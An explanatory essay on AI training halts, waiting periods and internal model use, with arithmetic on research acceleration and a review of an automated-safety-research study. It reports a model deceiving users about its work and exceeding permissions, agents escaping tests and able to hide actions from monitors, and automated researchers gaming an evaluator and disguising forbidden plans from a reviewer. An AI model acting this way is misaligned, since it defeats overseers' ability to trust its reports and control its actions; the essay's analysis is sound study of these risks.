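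So OpenAI used AI models to repair the systems in which it was about to resume training. That was probably sensible, since agents had found the earlier holes too. But even this broad pause allowed selected internal use of models, and an outsider would have struggled to tell a cluster running these tests from one running the work that OpenAI had stopped.

Outsiders also had little basis for judging whether OpenAI was ready to resume. The company disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched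 every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra that it had planned to launch in October. The model had failed to meet the company's safety standards, as *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also reported. It was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

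GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to exceed its permissions. It carried on with tasks without asking the user first and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so progress in alignment evidently doesn't carry over automatically from one version to the next.

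Jain, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, attributed the decision to OpenAI's very high standard for delivering models to users. That standard applies to release, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether the company's own researchers continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra. A deceptive model could put them at greater risk than customers because they work close to sensitive systems.

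The accounts also don't say what happened to the base model, the weights before the final rounds of training. If the faults came from reinforcement learning, OpenAI could discard the results of that stage and train its next model from the same base, which would be far cheaper than starting over. It could also build the next model from GPT-6.1 Astra itself and try to train the deception out. Reporter.gr reports that OpenAI will instead concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable.

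## How could internal use during a halt keep AI development accelerating?

If OpenAI's researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company cancelled its release, that use may affect the pace of AI development more than the cancellation does. A developer can make a lot of progress between large training runs. Its staff can use the model that triggered the halt to work out how to train the next one, so that the developer ends the halt with better methods, more data and a training run ready to start.

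### What staff can do without a large training run

Suppose the halt in the invented case lasts six months and covers only large training runs. The most direct use of the triggering model is then to look for better training algorithms. Training involves hundreds of choices, such as how the network's layers connect, how far the weights move at each step and what order the data arrives in. Better choices let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. The model can propose changes, write the code for them and compare the results. OpenAI's long-horizon model already did this on a small scale when it found the method that later entries in the public training contest cited.

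Researchers usually test a new idea on a series of small models rather than in a full-size run. They train the models with and without the change and check whether the benefit holds as the models grow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete more than 800 runs of that size in a day, according to the treaty's conversion figures. The treaty would ban the research behind such experiments, but a simpler halt might not. Thousands of copies of a capable model could perhaps design and interpret 800 experiments a day, which no human team could do.

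The model can also improve the developer's research code. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for each other, and better software reduces the waiting. If training goes from using 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed to using 50%, the next run takes a fifth less time. The run still needs the same number of operations, so faster software would weaken a limit on the number of chips but not a cap on FLOP.

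The triggering model can also produce synthetic training data, such as mathematics problems with solutions, programs with tests, or long simulated office tasks. Reinforcement learning needs environments of this sort, each with a way to score the result automatically. Producing them uses inference rather than training, so staff can build up a stock during the halt. If they keep only the answers that pass a check, the next model learns from better examples than the triggering model usually gives. Synthetic data can therefore advance the frontier of AI capability in a way that plain distillation cannot.

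Using a model to design chips would take much longer to speed up AI development. Engineers can use it to lay out circuits or look for errors, but a factory still has to make the chip and the developer has to install it. A six-month halt would probably end before this work affected the next training run. Over several years, better designs could matter a great deal, because faster chips could let a smaller cluster do forbidden work. New ways of manufacturing chips would take even longer, since Barnett notes that they have historically needed decades to mature.

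Staff can also use the halt to prepare the next run by choosing its design, cleaning its data and testing its software. If this preparation would take four months even without a halt, a six-month halt delays the next run by only two months.

All these routes except chip manufacturing benefit from the chips that the halt frees from training. If the invented developer trained on 100,000 chips and needs 16 for each copy of the model, it can now run more than 6,000 copies at once, or run fewer and use the remaining chips for experiments. Outsiders would have trouble telling which it chose. In 2026 METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

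### How much six months could add

A simple formula gives an idea of how far algorithmic efficiency could rise. Let g be the factor by which it grows in a normal year, u the factor by which the model multiplies the speed of research, and T the length of the halt in months. Over the halt, efficiency then grows by a factor of

g^(uT/12)

When g is 3, a team working at normal speed gains a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3) in six months. A team working twice as fast makes a year's progress in that time and gains a factor of 3.

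| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Gain in six months at normal speed (u = 1) | Gain in six months at double speed (u = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 60 |

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, so the table includes both extremes. This range is so wide that uncertainty about g matters more than uncertainty about u. A 60-fold gain in six months is hard to believe, and the formula probably becomes inaccurate well before that.

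Efficiency grows even in the middle column, where AI gives no help. A halt that stops only large runs lets ordinary research continue, even if staff lose access to the triggering model. That model accounts for only part of the difference between the columns, because staff who lost it would go back to an older one. If the older model made them 1.5 times as fast, the gain with g at 3 would be 2.3, rather than the 3 they would get with the triggering model.

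The formula assumes that past progress would continue without large runs. This may overstate progress during a halt, since some improvements that work in small models fail in large ones, and nobody could find out which until the halt ended. Past progress also came while companies were adding researchers and chips. The formula further assumes that the model speeds up every part of research equally, and that g comes from a period before AI gave much help. If g came from a recent period, multiplying by u would count some of AI's help twice.

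It also treats u as constant. If u changes, its average over the halt matters. Staff may learn to use a frozen model better, or give it more computation, so u could rise somewhat. But they cannot use their discoveries to train a better research assistant until training resumes. The halt interrupts the feedback loop in which each model helps to build a stronger one, but the gains still accumulate for the next run. If the rules permit post-training, part of the loop continues.

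These gains weaken a fixed compute cap. After a threefold gain, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what used to take 3 × 10²⁴, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. To keep the limit as strict as before, officials would have to cut it to about 3.3 × 10²³. If the cap stayed unchanged and g were 3, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of the halt would fit under it after about 25 months of research at normal speed, or about 13 months at double speed. If g were 6, it would fit after less than eight months at double speed.

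Lowering the cap only partly solves this, because small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A limit on measured capability, such as the one Pachocki proposed, does not loosen as algorithms improve, but those improvements would still reduce the compute needed to reach or exceed it.

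The same arithmetic applies to a voluntary delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. If g is 3 and u is 2, six weeks of unrestricted research would make the postponed run about 1.3 times as efficient. The actual gain may be smaller, since Amodei said the delay let Anthropic move staff to safety and monitoring.

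### Evidence on how much AI speeds up research

Internal use affects u, and most of the evidence on u comes from Anthropic. The company reported in June that, in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier and AI models wrote 80% of its code. Goldstein repeats these figures in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. They measure the quantity of code, which can grow much faster than knowledge of how to train a better model.

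Staff gave even larger numbers in informal Slack polls and interviews. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

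In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A halt triggered only at full automation would not stop any of the acceleration before that point.

Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) regards these later results as very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, because the gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks that the study missed. Both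 experiments also used tools from 2025, so they provide little evidence about an unreleased model from late 2026.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks conducting about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. The data included benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR.

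METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to findings quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup.

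The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analytical choices, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

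AI progress has accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability sped up in 2024, apparently when developers introduced reasoning models. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's figure has a similar limitation because Anthropic's index also concentrates on verifiable tasks.

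Readers cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, a leak of what researchers learn during a halt could speed up other companies too.

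Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration". According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's number is higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.

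The small differences between these estimates would matter if a halt depended on them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Benchmarks may soon be unable to settle such cases. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

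METR's doubling can't be used directly as u, because some of Anthropic's progress comes from using more computation. Suppose half of its progress before October 2025 came from better methods and half from growth in computation, which has continued at the same rate. If total progress is now 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI makes better methods arrive about 2.4 times as fast. If all the earlier progress had come from better methods, the figure would be about 1.7. With g at 3, efficiency would improve by a factor of 2.5 to 3.7 during a six-month halt. The real uncertainty is wider, since this range leaves out METR's margin of error.

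### Whether experiments and judgment hold progress back

Many people would object that writing code is only one part of research. Experiments need chips and time, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding instant, their output can at most double, provided every project needs the same mix of coding and other work.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to argue that the limit is less strict than this. Under a strict limit, staff would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa assumed that staff spent half their time coding before AI, that a line of code is worth as much as it was then, and that people can partly substitute code for other work. Under these assumptions, research output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. When he let AI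 speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the factor was between 2.3 and 2.7 (METR, 2026).

The argument is weakest on how much the extra code is worth. One commenter on Kwa's post described a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion. Others at METR disagree with it, and no one else had checked the mathematics.

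His calculation also leaves out the chips that experiments need. Suppose that progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computation for experiments, so that doubling either one multiplies progress by the square root of 2. Kwa's 2.8 then falls to about 1.7, which is much closer to what METR found. But a halt on large runs frees chips, and if the developer doubles the computation it spends on experiments, the figure rises to about 2.4. The need for chips is therefore a good reason to expect modest acceleration in normal times, but a weaker reason to expect it during a halt of this kind.

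METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computation for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its view had changed several times as it received more detail, according to thezvi. Anthropic expects that computation will entirely determine the pace once AI can build its own successors, as Goldstein reports. In that case, a halt that left the company's chips running would do little to slow research.

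The point about human judgment is stronger for now. METR heard that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and seldom contributes on its own. It concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. His extrapolation cannot show whether judgment will become a bottleneck before then. But human researchers can keep choosing experiments during a halt, and they have more time to do so because no large run needs their attention.

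A value of u around 2 therefore seems plausible for a developer like Anthropic, and 12 does not.

### Which halts would stop which routes

The table compares four kinds of halt. The last column assumes that people obey the ban on capabilities research. Whether outsiders could verify their compliance is a separate problem.

| Route | Only large runs stop | All training stops | Large runs stop and the developer seals the triggering model | Large runs and capabilities research stop |
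|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training algorithms | Continues | Slows sharply, since nobody can test ideas by training | Continues with older models | Stops |
| Research code | Continues | Continues | Continues with older models | Stops for training software |
| Synthetic data and environments | Continues | Continues, for use after the halt | Continues with older models | Stops |
| Small experiments | Continue | Stop | Continue with older models | Stop, except for other purposes such as safety |
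| Chip design | Continues | Continues | Continues with older models | Continues unless the ban covers hardware |
| Preparation of the next run | Continues | Continues without test runs | Continues with older models | Stops |
| Use of freed chips | Experiments and inference | Inference only | Experiments, and inference with older models | Other work, such as serving customers |

Stopping all training would end the small experiments that researchers need to tell good algorithms from bad ones. It would also stop a great deal of harmless work, including much safety research. Sealing the triggering model would remove only the extra speed it offers over its predecessor.

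A ban on capabilities research covers the most routes to faster AI development, but it is hard to define which work counts as capabilities research. For example, an engineer who makes the model cheaper to run for customers also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because much of the computation in that training goes into generating answers.

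## Would a waiting period keep a new model from speeding up its successor?

A waiting period bars staff from using a new model for capabilities research for a fixed time after training. They may keep using its predecessors, so the rule is narrower than a ban on that research. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed requiring waiting periods by law and announced that Anthropic would try a shorter one immediately.

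### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in American legislation. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a broader power to control the pace of frontier AI development.

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has for years used its models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, models would build their own successors without any human intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks that no model can do this yet, that one may be able to soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously. He proposes the waiting period to draw a line between the two ends. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Developers would be barred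 from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days and applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Amodei also wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts using a new frontier model internally. Under his framework, even the exempt work would begin with a risk assessment.

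The essay also covers two other measures. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says general releases of new frontier models are on hold until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse. These measures affect when the next model starts training and who can buy the current ones. The waiting period instead restricts what Anthropic's researchers may do with a model they have just finished, and so does the company's decision to delay the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

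### How much work a wait removes

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, and each one doubles the speed of research compared with its predecessor. Without a wait, the 120 days hold 240 days' worth of work at the old speed. With a 60-day wait, staff work at the old speed for 60 days and at double speed for the other 60, which makes 180 days' worth. In general, if T is the interval between models, s the speed-up and w the wait, the interval holds

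w + s(T − w)

days' worth of work. The last column of the table assumes that the next model needs 240 days' worth of research however long that takes.

| Wait | Work done in 120 days, at the old speed | Share of the extra work removed | Time until the next model is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 days | 0% | 120 days |
| 14 days | 226 days | 12% | 127 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50% | 150 days |
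| 90 days | 150 days | 75% | 165 days |

Removing half of the extra work delays the next model by only 30 days, and the delay is shorter if the new model is a smaller improvement. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled compares two periods rather than two successive models. If a new model makes research only 20% faster than its predecessor did, a 60-day wait delays the next model by 10 days.

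The wait removes a share of the extra work equal to its length divided by the interval between models (w/T), whatever the speed-up. A fixed wait therefore becomes stricter as models arrive more often. If the interval shrank to 60 days, a 60-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research until its successor was finished. This supports Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. However, staff would still get a better research assistant every 60 days, though it would be one generation old.

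The delays add up over several models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total delay using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The 126-day figure is not surprising, since four models in a row would lose 120 days in total in the example above.

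Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay two earlier milestones: full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. His figures and those of Gould and Bostock come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

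By the same method, Lifland estimates that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research would continue during those six weeks. The comparison makes the 14-day wait look slightly more effective than it should, because he assumes that Anthropic would repeat the wait for every model but postpone pre-training only once.

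In September, Amodei argued that delaying critical capabilities by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay them that long.

A waiting period also gives testers time to study a model before it helps build the next one. If the model deceives its users or quietly exceeds its instructions, it is better to find out before it has written part of its successor's training code. Fourteen days could be useful for that even if the wait barely slows development.

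### What staff could still do during the wait

Gould and Bostock say the delay is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A longer wait would delay research more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a version of this that would let only models trained at least nine months earlier conduct or assist AI research. In the example, staff would work with models two or three generations behind the newest and do only about 53 days' worth of work in the 120 days, instead of 240. This drastic restriction would hold developers to less than half the pace they already had.

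Staff can also prepare work during the wait. They can choose experiments and write the code for them with an older model, so that thousands of copies of the new one can start on day 61. They cannot save unused chip time, so this recovers only part of what they lost. But if they would have needed 30 days to adapt their tools to the new model anyway, they lose only 30 days of useful access in a 60-day wait.

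The model's outputs are harder to deal with. During the wait, the model could solve programming problems for customers or write test cases for safety researchers, both of which Amodei would allow. As during a halt, the developer could save these outputs to train the next model. It is unclear whether saving them for that purpose would break the rule, since nobody would have used the model for capabilities research during the wait. A careful law would therefore cover the model's outputs as well as its use.

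The law must also define which models have to wait. Suppose it requires a wait only when a model improves by more than 10% on an agreed index. A developer that improves its model by 8% four times in a row ends up 36% ahead without ever having to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) closes this gap by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so the second 8% step would require a wait.

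The starting date matters just as much. If the clock starts at the first checkpoint, a 60-day wait could end before training finishes. annawang proposes that developers file a checkpoint's hash (a short fingerprint of its exact weights) with an auditor, and that the wait for that checkpoint start when the hash is filed. Developers could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because their methods would keep improving while training was paused. An auditor could also release a named checkpoint early in an emergency, for example if a new model could counter one that was already causing damage.

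Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as capabilities research during its 14-day trial. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this boundary but mentions nobody who checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. It makes a similar complaint about the pre-training delay, since no outsider saw the original November date. The author accepts that something probably moved, though, because the company disclosed the delay to investors in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

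### Too weak, or too much power for the government

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if China proves determined to race. Representative Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence, thinks slowing development is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

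Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei gives no grounds for believing it is possible, and asks whether he would still oppose a pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states would be much weaker against such a pause.

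Critics have also noticed that Anthropic adopted a 14-day period while recommending 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes this to the need to balance safety against pressure from investors. Amodei responds that Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately working on its successor. He also wrote, in arguing for a law, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and this is a fair criticism of his own trial too.

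Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the established companies to write the rules and keep others out, as Freedom Bunker reports. Hot Air's opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the outside auditors would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

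Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process so that they don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. This matters most for the power to block models, because somebody has to judge how dangerous a model is. A fixed wait gives officials much less discretion, at least until they want to extend it. Whether it favours established companies depends on the definition of a new frontier model. Companies that are catching up don't have to wait if the rule covers only models that are significantly better than anything that exists, as in Anthropic's trial, but they do if each model is compared with the company's own previous one.

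A wait may still help rivals. A law would impose the same wait on every American company at the frontier, whereas Anthropic currently waits alone. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. A 14-day wait would delay the developer in the example by about a week per model, which is tolerable, but Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

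Chinese developers are further behind, though rarely by more than 6 to 12 months, according to Amodei. ChinaTalk considers restrictions on how companies work, including limits on using AI to automate AI research, and concludes that they would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to learn from. Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and he supports three bills to do so, according to thezvi.

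A wait could still help rivals, because the rule restricts research use but not sales. If the developer sells its new model during the wait, researchers at a foreign company that the law doesn't cover could use it to improve their own models, while the developer's staff could not. Delaying general release until the wait ends would prevent most of this.

None of this is close to becoming law. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei cited no bill text or sponsor for the speed limit. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have shown interest in AI legislation but may face a hostile White House.

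### A fixed wait or a safety condition

The alternative is to keep the model out of capabilities research until it meets a safety condition. Amodei would also like something similar. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his idea of checkpoints, where a model that reached a defined capability level could advance only if there was evidence that it had specific safety properties. Pachocki's proposed limits also depend on a safety condition.

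A fixed wait is much easier to apply. Once everyone agrees on the starting date, nobody has to decide whether the model is safe, and companies can plan around the end date. But the wait ends on that date even if the tests have gone badly or have barely begun. annawang expects problems to take longer to surface in more capable models, particularly when the models work in large groups or on very long tasks. For that reason, annawang would start with a 10-day wait and possibly increase it to 90 days.

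A safety condition gives the developer a reason to do the safety work, since that is the only way to get the model back. But it requires a test that can show a model is safe enough, and no such test is generally accepted. If the standard is too vague, a developer can argue within a week that the model meets it, and if it is too strict, the ban never ends. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable in the current state of risk assessment, and for now he would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research.

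Amodei's power of extension combines the two approaches, but it puts the burden on the agency. If officials are slow or short of staff, the developer can use its model on day 61 by default. With a minimum wait followed by a safety condition, the developer would have to persuade the agency first. That seems better for a model that has already failed a test.

A triggering model is in that position, and a fixed wait works poorly for it because the wait can end before the halt does. If the invented developer's halt lasts 180 days and its model has a 90-day wait, staff are allowed to use the model for capabilities research during the second half of the halt. If the model doubles their speed, they complete 270 days' worth of work at the old speed before training resumes. They would complete 360 with no wait, and 180 if the ban lasted for the whole halt. The ban on using a triggering model for capabilities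 research should therefore last at least as long as the halt.

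## Should safety research on the frozen model be exempt?

Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on safety, security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). A halt that kept a triggering model out of capabilities research would probably have a similar exemption. But a safety research exemption can cover two kinds of work, and a rule could easily allow one and forbid the other. The first is research on the model, in which people test the frozen model, look inside it and try to find out why it misbehaves. The second is research by the model, in which it works as an automated researcher, proposing and trying out ways to make AI safer.

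### Research on the model

The model that triggered the halt may be the only one that shows the failures researchers need to study. Suppose the invented developer's testers find that their model hides failed steps from its users. The previous model may never do this, or may do it too rarely to study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most advanced models or were too minor in weaker ones to justify one. Researchers need examples of such a failure to build a test for it, and only the new model supplies them. Saved records, like those OpenAI relied on after it sealed the Hugging Face prototype, are a poor substitute for new experiments.

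Researchers can do much of this work without changing the weights. They can put the model in simulated situations and observe what it does. They can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and look for a pattern that appears when the model deceives. A small separate classifier, called a probe, can then detect that pattern. OpenAI already runs classifiers on activations to monitor its most capable models when they use tools, and the whole monitoring system adds about 20% to the computation needed for the inference it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

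Testing a fix usually requires training the model, which a strict freeze forbids. Researchers would have to try their fixes on smaller models and hope they also worked on the frozen one. An exemption could let them train a copy, provided they sealed or deleted it afterwards.

The main objection to safety research on the frozen model is that the model might break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. That risk is a reason to contain the model, but not a strong reason to leave it unstudied, particularly if the developer hopes to train a similar model later.

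### Research by the model

People who want AI to do safety research argue that there are too few human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one well-specified problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. If AI speeds up capabilities research while people do safety research by hand, safety will probably fall behind. A halt also frees chips that could run automated researchers.

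Chen and colleagues' experiment, published in August 2026, provides some of the best evidence that this can work. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic. They built automated researchers from its Claude Opus 4.8 model and had them repair small open-weight models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each run dealt with one of ten failures:

- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's false belief
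- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in material that the model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
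- concealing uncertainty.

A run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip, and sent the new weights to a separate evaluator. They shared results and code so they could build on each other's methods. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used benchmark data or trained the target on a stronger model's outputs.

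The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions.

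The automated researchers found methods that reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the researchers had never seen and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

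Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. The automated researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Giving them a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

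The contest between people and automated researchers was unfair, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. People submitted an idea once, while the automated researchers saw their scores and tried again. The automated researchers' winning result was the best of roughly 150, so luck also inflated it. A proposal scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved, which was harder on people because they could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger still by comparing 85% of the gap closed on deception with 20% for people, which is an average over six people's proposals. The best automated method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

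A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, in ten they made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the reported results came from this cheating. But Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and confirmed the cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three.

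Chen and colleagues list other limits. They studied only failures that existing tests can measure, checked a narrow set of abilities for damage, and did not find out whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also expect harder failures to appear only during work that lasts for days, where researchers cannot try hundreds of fixes at half an hour each.

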